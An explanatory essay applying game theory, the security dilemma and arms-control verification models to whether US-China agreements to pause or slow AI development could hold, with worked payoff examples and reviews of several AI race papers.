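# Whether agreements to slow technological competition survive the need to stay prepared

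## Why the need for preparedness can undo an agreement to slow down

Rivals sometimes agree to develop a technology more slowly than they could, or to compete less hard. Naval powers have agreed to limit their warships, and nuclear powers have given up some kinds of weapons test. Such an agreement can benefit every party by saving money and avoiding the dangers of a race. But it also leaves each party with less of the capability it would need if another party cheated or a threat came from elsewhere. Preparedness means keeping that capability, so the wish to stay prepared is a standing reason to refuse to slow down.

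The United States and China faced this conflict over artificial intelligence (AI) in the autumn of 2026. They compete for the lead, but some of the dangers threaten both. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists the hacking of infrastructure, help with building biological weapons, and loss of control over AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves). Slower development would give both countries more time to deal with these dangers. But when CBS News asked President Donald Trump in November whether America should accept AI risks to beat China, he said he did not mind guardrails but opposed any regulation that would put the US in "a deep second position". In the same interview, quoted in Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*, he said the country would be at "an unbelievable disadvantage" without the technology.

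The agreements that Trump and President Xi Jinping did reach do not limit the speed of AI development. In September they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither would restrain development. Neither includes enforcement or verification (checking by inspection, sensors or records that parties keep to a limit). In Shenzhen in November, they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

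### Two games

In a collective action problem, when each actor does what is best for itself, all of them end up worse off than if they had all held back. Bharath Reddy, who studies the geopolitics of technology at the Takshashila Institution, sees this problem at two levels in AI. In The Indian Express article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, he argues that a company that delays a product or spends heavily on safety may lose ground to other companies, and that a government that restrains its companies may lose ground to other governments.

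The textbook model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two parties, A and B, each choose to slow down or to race. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed. A promise to slow down does not help unless something would make a side worse off for breaking it.

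In the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau, joint restraint is everyone's first choice. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if any one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing.

| Stag hunt | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A should slow if it expects B to slow, and race if it expects B to race. Neither side gains by racing while the other keeps the agreement. The agreement can still fail, because A cannot be sure that B will slow, and slowing alone is the worst outcome for A.

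If the numbers are amounts rather than ranks, and *p* is the probability that B slows, then slowing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing is therefore better when *p* is above 1/2. If being caught unready would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, slowing is better only when *p* is above 7/8. An A that is 80% sure B will slow does better by slowing in the first case and by racing in the second, even though A is no greedier and B is no less honest.

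*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Robert Jervis, 1978) describes how doubt creates more doubt in the stag hunt. One hunter may fear that another misunderstands the situation, cannot resist a rabbit, or distrusts a third. If he says so, the others have a reason to expect him to leave, which makes it more sensible for them to leave first. Jervis also notes that the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma become more alike over time. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the only rational choice, but if the parties expect to keep meeting indefinitely, each would give up its power to cheat provided the others gave up theirs.

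It is unclear which strategic game the United States and China are playing. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that his government opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence), according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Game theorists call it deadlock when a government prefers an open race to joint restraint. In that case, there is no agreement that fear could undo. Sometimes, though, officials have not considered restraint by both sides. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about building a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson compared the cases in which only Britain built, only Russia built, and both built, but he left out the case in which neither did. He conceded that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and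 be no better off, but he still recommended building.

### The security dilemma

In both games, racing hurts the other side by assumption. The security dilemma explains why racing often does this even when neither side means harm. What one side does to protect itself makes the other less safe, so both arm. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade and colonies. The contest over AI chips follows the same pattern. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that days before the Shenzhen summit, the US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

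Jervis argues that the strength of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. The balance between attack and defence also affects crises, because a side that gains by striking first has reason not to wait.

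The other variable is whether states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. If they can, peaceful states can recognise one another and get warning when a neighbour starts to acquire offensive measures. They can also agree to ban offensive measures and keep defensive ones. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
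| **Defensive and offensive measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | The dilemma remains, but states can often all be secure enough. Jervis places most of history here. |
| **Defensive and offensive measures differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. States get warning and must watch closely. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to acquire the means of attack. |

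Leaders' beliefs about weapons matter as much as the weapons themselves. Jervis argues that Europe could have been in the doubly stable situation in the first decade of the twentieth century, since trenches and machine guns already favoured the defender. But its leaders believed that attackers had the advantage, and planned to strike quickly.

For an agreement to slow a technology, the second variable may be the harder of the two, because research is often more ambiguous than finished weapons. Jervis's example is the missile submarine, which can hide at sea and retaliate after an attack but is a poor weapon against the other side's submarines. A peaceful country could therefore show its intentions by giving up research into hunting submarines. But without that research, it would not know what the other side might be able to do, and could not be confident that its own submarines were safe.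 Reddy points to a similar ambiguity in AI, where models that can find weaknesses in computer systems for an attacker may also be among the best tools for finding and repairing them. That puts at least this part of AI in the upper row of the table, but determining its column requires measurement.

The framework applies only to states that would be content with things as they are, and some are not. According to Jervis, Britain's leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited grievances partly because they were so alert to the danger of provoking a needless war. *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* reports that Jervis came to argue that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War, a conclusion that stunned his fellow scholar Gavin. When two sides want incompatible things, reassurance does not resolve their main dispute.

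### What the parties limit, and whom they fear

Some agreements limit the speed of development by capping results, such as the size of a ship, or the inputs closest to results, such as the computing power that goes into an AI system. This group includes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. The heads of several AI companies called for pacing in 2026. Other agreements limit work pressure, such as the length of the working week or the use of night shifts.

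A limit on work pressure is probably both easier to reverse and less reassuring to rely on than a limit on lines of research. A country that has shortened the week in its arms factories can lengthen it again in an emergency, though it will not recover the output it has already given up. A laboratory that has stayed away from a line of research for two years may lack knowledge that extra hours supply only slowly. But a party can infer rather little from a limit on hours about what its rival will have at the end, because the rival can hire more people or find a better method.

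Whether an agreement reduces the danger also depends on whether the feared rival has signed it. If A fears B and both have signed, the agreement makes A safer as long as B complies, and inspection can help A check that. If both fear an outsider who never signed, even perfect compliance by A and B does nothing to hold the outsider back, and may let it catch up. Winston Churchill had this worry as First Lord of the Admiralty, when small states were buying large warships. "It is sport to them. It is death to us", he wrote, in a passage that Jervis quotes. He feared that some diplomatic combination might bring those ships into line against Britain.

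A shared fear of outsiders can lead rivals to negotiate. Reddy observes, for example, that neither the American nor the Chinese government has an interest in seeing powerful hacking tools spread to criminals. But this fear gives them a much stronger motive to control who gets the technology than to stop improving it themselves.

### The argument against slowing down

The case against an agreement to slow down rests on four premises:

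1. Rivals may not comply.
2. Falling behind is very costly.
3. Preparedness requires the same work that the agreement limits.
4. A violation cannot be found and answered in time.

If all four are true, a party that keeps the agreement is vulnerable to breakout, in which a rival secretly or openly exceeds the agreed limit to gain a lead that the others cannot counter in time. A cautious party will then refuse to sign, or will sign and keep working in secret, and its rivals will expect this.

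The argument requires all of its premises. If the second is false, a party could tolerate being cheated now and then. If the third is false, it could keep up its defences within the agreement. If the fourth is false, it could wait for evidence of cheating and still respond. Whether it can wait depends on the response window, the time between discovering a breakout and the breakout becoming decisive. Inspection lengthens this window by revealing the breakout earlier. Jervis adds that splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones also helps, since each side then risks little at any one step.

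The premises can also hold to different degrees, and a stronger one can make up for a weaker one. In the stag hunt above, a 20% chance of cheating was tolerable when being caught unready did little harm, but not when it was a disaster. Someone who thinks that losing a race would be ruinous can therefore reject an agreement while believing that the rival will very probably keep it.

When the threat comes from outsiders, the first premise needs no defence, because they have promised nothing. The fourth then depends on whether the parties would notice an outsider's progress early enough to drop their limits and catch up. In either case, it may be difficult to find out what has happened. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche writes that if AI agents from one country got into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the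 other that this was not a deliberate attack.

### How preparedness could make restraint safer

The opposing claim accepts that parties must be prepared, but holds that being prepared can make restraint easier. Jervis argues that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated does not have to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. It can wait for the other side to act before responding, so it can keep fewer arms in the meantime, which gives its neighbours less to fear. In the stag hunt, good defences reduce the loss from misplaced trust, which lowers the confidence A needs in B from 7/8 back towards 1/2.

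American officials and scientists argued over this when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Both camps wanted the country to be safe, but they disagreed about the second premise, which concerns how much harm a temporary disadvantage would do.

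Preparedness can help sustain an agreement to slow down, but it must be combined with repeated dealings or with verification that removes the gain from cheating. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, making betrayal less painful does not make restraint the better choice as long as slowing alone remains the worst outcome. The kind of protection also matters. Jervis thinks it best if a state would suffer little from being cheated and a great deal from the collapse of cooperation, so that it can risk trusting others and still has a reason to cooperate. Security that comes from being stronger than everyone else fails this test because it also makes it easier to exploit them. Around 1960, some American analysts even argued that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better.

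Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve AI talks with China. This lends some support to the idea that a secure party negotiates more easily. But a lead is the form of security most likely to alarm the side catching up, and Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

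Much therefore depends on the third premise, and on whether a party can do protective work without also building what its rival fears. Direct evidence on this comes from measurements of cyber defence and from older cases in which governments allowed defensive research under a weapons ban or relaxed limits on working hours to rearm. The first premise is mainly a historical question. Treaties on warships, nuclear tests and biological weapons, pauses in virus research, and the recent conduct of AI companies and governments show who complied and for how long. Experiments, crisis games and surveys add evidence about when people expect betrayal, though the participants risk far less than a government would.

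For the second premise, measurements of the AI lead indicate how far behind a party would fall, and game models show how large the loss from falling behind must be before pausing is no longer worthwhile. The models cannot establish that the loss is actually that large. For the fourth premise, models of monitored pauses compare the time a breakout needs with the time detection and response take, and the nuclear test bans provide a record of what inspectors and instruments could detect.

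## Game models of the choice between racing and pausing

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt take their payoffs as given, whereas models of technology races derive them from quantities that researchers could at least try to estimate, such as the chance that a rushed project ends in disaster and how much worse off the loser would be. These quantities determine which game two rivals are playing, and some kinds of preparedness change them.

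### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams each get 1 minus their enmity towards it, so with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

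In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others kept theirs. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so teams gain little by taking fewer precautions. When μ is close to 0, they take no precautions at all.

The danger also depends on what the teams know. With μ set to 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
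|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking risks. If every team's capability is public, the leader sets its precautions by how close the second team is, and takes hardly any when it is barely ahead. Sharing information about capabilities and adding teams do not always make the race more dangerous. When both enmity and μ are low, the race can be safer if every team knows all the capabilities than if each knows only its own. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that takes risks.

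This result gives limited reason for caution about inspection. In the model, the harm comes from knowing how capable a rival is, whereas an inspector checks whether the rival has kept a promise, and the teams make no promises. In practice, though, an inspector who counts a rival's chips learns something about both its capability and its compliance.

### When a pause serves a state's own interest

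In the 2013 model, nothing is worse than defeat by a hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, drop this limit. They ask when it would be in a state's own interest to pause the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economically relevant work. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model has two states and four main quantities:

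- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead of the follower.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much better off the winner is than the loser. It runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- *C* is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C* to both states.
- Uncertainty, σ, governs how far the stronger side can count on winning. A larger σ leaves more to luck.

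Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. This figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely, and the paper acknowledges that it is very uncertain. Racing also makes a state faster. When the two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, a state that races alone wins 82% of the time.

Let *L* be the rival's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. A state should answer a pause with a pause if

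*C* > (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × *L* − 1,

and it should pause even against a rival that races if

*C* > (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × *L* − 1.

These thresholds divide the possibilities into what Roussel and colleagues call four worlds. In safe harmony, both states pause. The trust world is a stag hunt. In subversion, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. In preemption, both race. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas place the worlds as follows:

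| | Equal sides | Leader wins 88% of the time if both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | *C* below 1.59 | *C* below 1.35 |
| Trust | *C* from 1.59 to 8.86 | does not occur |
| Subversion | does not occur | *C* from 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe harmony | *C* above 8.86 | *C* above 3.56 |

Roussel and colleagues associate preemption with nearly equal rivals. By their formulas, restraint is harder to sustain when one state has a moderate lead than when the two are exactly equal. When the leader would win about 79% of the time, both states race at any *C* up to about 3.1, because the follower is far enough behind to want a shortcut but close enough to frighten the leader.

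A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain. For equal sides, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.59 to 0.81 and the second from 8.86 to 5.91. More uncertainty also helps. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.76 and 2.16, because a state that races alone then wins only 68% of the time.

The second finding is weaker than it looks, because it is about luck in a race that somebody will finish. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its equations one side always wins, however large σ is. The model also uses the 15% to set both the danger of racing and the speed gained by racing. If a state could gain the same speed with less danger, it would need a higher *C* before it paused.

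### Whether the race is a problem of trust

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work.) In this model, a country that pauses for safety while its rival continues always loses security. They conclude that competition drives both countries to the lowest workable level of alignment, the degree to which AI systems do what people intend, and call this a prisoner's dilemma.

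In the security formula, an extra unit of capability adds one unit of security whatever the rival does, so each country races. Defences that made the rival's AI less threatening would lower ψ, but both countries would still race. If ψ is below 1, both countries gain security when they race at the same speed, so the game is a deadlock. It is a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is above 1 or if the harm from misaligned AI is counted separately. Catalini and colleagues leave that harm out of the formula because they treat domination by a rival as an immediate danger and misalignment as a later one. Some governments may well think this way, but that does not show that they weigh the dangers correctly.

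In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the same fear of domination but reach the opposite conclusion. They accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. But they argue that the prospect of such an advantage gives rivals a reason to attack a project before it finishes. A system able to defeat a superpower's army could also destroy its own makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. A state that races alone would therefore do worse than it would under joint restraint, which makes the race a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt.

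Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1/9 chance, or about 11%, that its rival will too. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still work.

In another example in the same paper, a state needs much more trust in its rival to hold back. Suppose the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build unless it becomes more than 90% sure that China would also hold back. Katzke and Futerman use the example to show how a state could knowingly risk human extinction, and they argue that the risks of war and the collapse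 of democracy are further reasons not to race. Still, describing the race as a trust problem does not specify how much confidence a state needs in its rival, which could be 11% or 90%.

The choice between racing and pausing depends heavily on what the winner would gain. Katzke and Futerman say a decisive advantage would require a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains or interfere with them. The new capability would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

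Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give several reasons to doubt that a race would produce such a winner. AI at level 30, for example, might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large leads are hard to build if each advance takes more resources than the last, and followers can train their own systems on the leader's outputs. A state could also sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its model. AI companies are generally thought to reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security. The usual reply is that AI could soon speed up its own development and turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make it more likely that everyone lost control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. They do not regard any of these points as conclusive.

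*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a similar disagreement about nuclear deterrence. Some analysts fear that AI could find and destroy hidden submarines and mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could prevent this and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

Making the prize for winning a race smaller does not by itself make restraint the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma between two rivals, A and B, in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2 and pausing alone 0. They lower the joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because the winner may not dominate. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But A should still race if it has any doubt that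 B will pause. If B pauses, A gets 3 either way, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. A is therefore indifferent only when it is certain that B will pause. Something else has to make pausing the better choice, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look to cooperation and deterrence for that.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from the papers above. Two equal sides each choose to pause or race. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, and a side that races alone wins 90% of the time. Each side that races adds an independent 15% risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe gives both sides −*C*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore 85% if one side races and 72.25% (0.85 × 0.85) if both do.

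| | Value to A | With *W* = 1 | With *W* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 1 − 0.5*W* | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Only A races | 0.85(1 − 0.1*W*) − 0.15*C* | 0.765 − 0.15*C* | 0.8075 − 0.15*C* |
| Only B races | 0.85(1 − 0.9*W*) − 0.15*C* | 0.085 − 0.15*C* | 0.4675 − 0.15*C* |
| Both race | 0.7225(1 − 0.5*W*) − 0.2775*C* | 0.3613 − 0.2775*C* | 0.5419 − 0.2775*C* |

In the first case, *W* = 1. If B pauses, A should pause when 0.5 is more than 0.765 − 0.15*C*, so *C* must be above 0.265/0.15, or about 1.77. If B races, A should still pause when 0.085 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.3613 − 0.2775*C*, so *C* must be above 0.2763/0.1275, or about 2.17. When *C* is below 1.77, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both sides race. Between the two thresholds, it is a stag hunt. Above 2.17, each side pauses whatever the other does.

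If both sides build defences that cut *W* to 0.5, the same two comparisons give 0.0575/0.15, or about 0.38, and 0.0744/0.1275, or about 0.58. At *C* = 1, for instance, undefended sides both race and expect about 0.08 each, while defended sides both pause and get 0.75 each.

The gap between the thresholds is much narrower in this model than in the one by Roussel and colleagues, where the range that depends on trust runs from 1.59 to 8.86 for equal sides. This is mainly because only the winner can cause the catastrophe in their model, so a second racer does not raise the risk above 15%. In this model a second racer raises it from 15% to 27.75%, which gives a side more reason to stay out even when its rival is racing. If the loser of a real race would keep building after it had lost, 27.75% is closer to the truth. Roussel and colleagues list this possibility among the limits of their model.

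Other changes to the example, each made with *W* = 1 unless the table gives another value, show which kinds of preparedness help.

| | A pause answers a pause when *C* exceeds | Pausing alone pays when *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.77 | 2.17 |
| Defences cut *W* to 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| A lone racer wins 95% of the time | 2.05 | 2.50 |
| A lone racer wins 70% of the time | 0.63 | 0.83 |
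| Each racer adds a 5% risk | 7.10 | 7.50 |

Preparedness that limits the damage from losing the race favours a pause. Examples are networks that a rival's AI cannot break into and nuclear forces that it cannot find. Preparedness that helps a side win by racing alone works against a pause, because it increases the reward for breaking an agreement. A reserve of chips could have either effect. It could help its owner sprint ahead, or it could help a side that has paused catch up with a cheat, which would lower the cheat's chance of winning towards 70%. The reserve would only help with catching up if its owner discovered the cheating in time.

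Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a small prize partly because rivals can steal the leader's work. A country that secures its models against theft makes them safer from criminals, but it also makes a lead last longer and so raises *W* for its rival.

The outcome also depends on who builds the defences. Suppose only A has them. If *C* is 2, A will pause whatever B does, and once B knows this, it should pause too, so one side's defences are enough to solve the problem of trust. If *C* is 1, A still pauses, but B, which has no defences, races. To get B to pause, A has to make losing less frightening for B as well, perhaps by promising to share the benefits of its AI or by leaving B's nuclear deterrent alone.

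Defences against the catastrophe itself can leave both sides worse off. Suppose that better emergency controls make the catastrophe half as bad, cutting *C* from 2 to 1, while *W* stays at 1. The two sides could have paused together at *C* = 2 and received 0.5 each, but at *C* = 1 they both race and expect 0.08 each. Such controls are still worth having if the sides would race anyway, but they do not strengthen an agreement to pause.

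### Where the models are weak

Real races have more than two players, and each player contains groups with different interests. Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to make a pause harder to sustain. They also note that an American government faces a presidential election every four years and may prefer a policy that helps it win to one that serves the country over decades. For such a government, *W* includes the political damage from having let China get ahead, and much of *C* may fall after it has left office. AI companies also have their own payoffs. A pause could therefore fail even if it were in both countries' interests, because nobody with the power to order it would benefit.

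Governments also act on the costs they perceive, which may be far from the true ones. In the last row of the table above, someone who thinks each racer adds a 5% risk needs to believe *C* is above 7.1 before agreeing to a mutual pause, four times the figure for someone who thinks the risk is 15%. Disagreement about *C* can also produce subversion between sides of equal ability. With *W* = 1, if A puts *C* at 3 and B puts it at 1, A pauses and B races. Even two governments that both put *C* at 2 may race if each believes the other takes the danger less seriously.

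Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising. They point to open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 American executive order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year. These are evidence of concern, but only weak evidence about whether *C* has crossed any threshold, because *C* measures harm relative to the value of winning, and the belief that AI will be immensely powerful raises both. Trump's opposition to controls on superintelligence suggests that, for at least one government, the value of winning has risen as fast as the harm.

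Perceptions of the race itself are just as unreliable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that merely believing an adversary is months from a breakthrough could destabilise international relations, because rivals would act on rumours. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. Fearon may be right that nuclear deterrents would survive, but a government that doubts this will behave as though *W* were close to 1. Defences therefore support restraint only to the extent that the people deciding whether to race believe the defences will work.

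The models also have states choose once and simultaneously, so they cannot represent one state's decision to race leading its rival to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. In the worked example it should, unless *C* is above 2.17. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that starts racing may convince its rival that it has to race as well. In 2025 they thought that no race to AGI was yet under way, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still wrote that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American policy based on the assumption that China will race could cause it to do so.

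Jervis observed that spreading the choice over several moves limits what a side risks at each one. But a side's reasons for pausing can weaken over time. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to remain rational only until another month of safety work is worth less than the chance to get ahead. An agreement that both sides were right to sign could therefore break down later, even if neither misjudged the other.

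## Models of how long a monitored pause can last

If each side could immediately see the other break an agreement, neither would have to trust the other. Inspections could make this possible, but rivals seldom accept enough of them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is often because rivals fear what inspectors might learn. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

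### When inspection reveals enough and is still safe

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states, A and B, bargain repeatedly over a dispute. In each round, B can secretly invest in new arms, with a small chance of success. A may detect the attempt and never gets a false alarm. B can stay closed, which leaves A to rely on spies and satellites, or let in inspectors, which makes detection more likely. If A catches B, the deal ends and the two states either go back to arming or go to war.

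Leaving out the discounting of future rounds, B will keep the deal if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given round, τ is the chance that A detects one that hasn't yet succeeded, and *k* is what the attempt costs. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new arms than under punishment, and *S* is what the two sides together save by having a deal. The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, because A can offer B no more than *S* for complying. For example, if *S* is 2, *G* is 8, *k* is 0.1 and λ is 10%, A must detect at least 28% of attempts. If B can arm twice as fast, so that λ is 20%, A must detect at least 69%.

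That is the transparency requirement. A security requirement sets an upper limit on openness: A must not learn so much from inspections that it would rather attack, or arm, than keep the deal. If A's own intelligence meets the transparency requirement, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. If not, they need a level of inspection that meets both requirements, and sometimes no such level exists. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model so that both states arm and inspect. A severe conflict between the requirements on either side is then enough to prevent a deal.

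If inspection is cheap and harmless, the model always permits a deal, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would learn immediately if B cheated and would be no worse off than if there had never been a deal.

### The evidence from past negotiations

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. Its Special Security Office was responsible both for hiding those programmes and for protecting Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the hiding without also learning how he was protected. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the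 obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would have been avoided without this conflict between inspection and the regime's security. The recordings support their explanation of the obstruction, but their conclusion about the war is less certain because Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, where spies and reporters could see them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low some of its stocks had fallen. Another explanation, suggested by Jervis's argument, is that governments limited the weapons they considered offensive, but Coe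 and Vaynman found little support for it in British and American records. Governments discussed the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons, but each tended to call the weapons it relied on defensive.

The Cold War is a closer comparison. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to escape detection by satellites. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed inspecting a single missile factory. A sensor at the gate would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The two sides then signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The weapons and the rivals were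 the same in both rounds, so this is good evidence that the form of inspection mattered. But the Soviet leadership had also changed, and now saw its military's objections as mostly a cover for bureaucratic incompetence.

These cases show that the problem is real in very different settings. They are weaker evidence of how often it is decisive, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and had to judge the severity of the conflict from what officials wrote. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, which are not large physical objects and look much like civilian software. Their theory gives mixed predictions for AI, because a data centre is as conspicuous as a shipyard, but it is as hard to tell whether the work inside is military or civilian as it is with software.

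### How a leader loses time while nobody cheats

Coe and Vaynman assume that the speed of arming stays the same from round to round. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a working paper by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, lets that speed rise during the agreement. It tests agreements like Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified American and Chinese pause. Gan used an AI system to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, then checked the output.

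The model covers progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from, copying or buying what the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it helps the follower most when it is far behind and less as it catches up.

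Suppose the leader stops. If δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at that moment, then with research at a constant speed

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / δ.

The follower's catch-up time is always longer than the leader's original lead if the follower was keeping pace before the pause. It is twice as long when diffusion supplies about four times as much progress as the follower's own research. Gan's main example has a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. These figures imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion, and that diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month.

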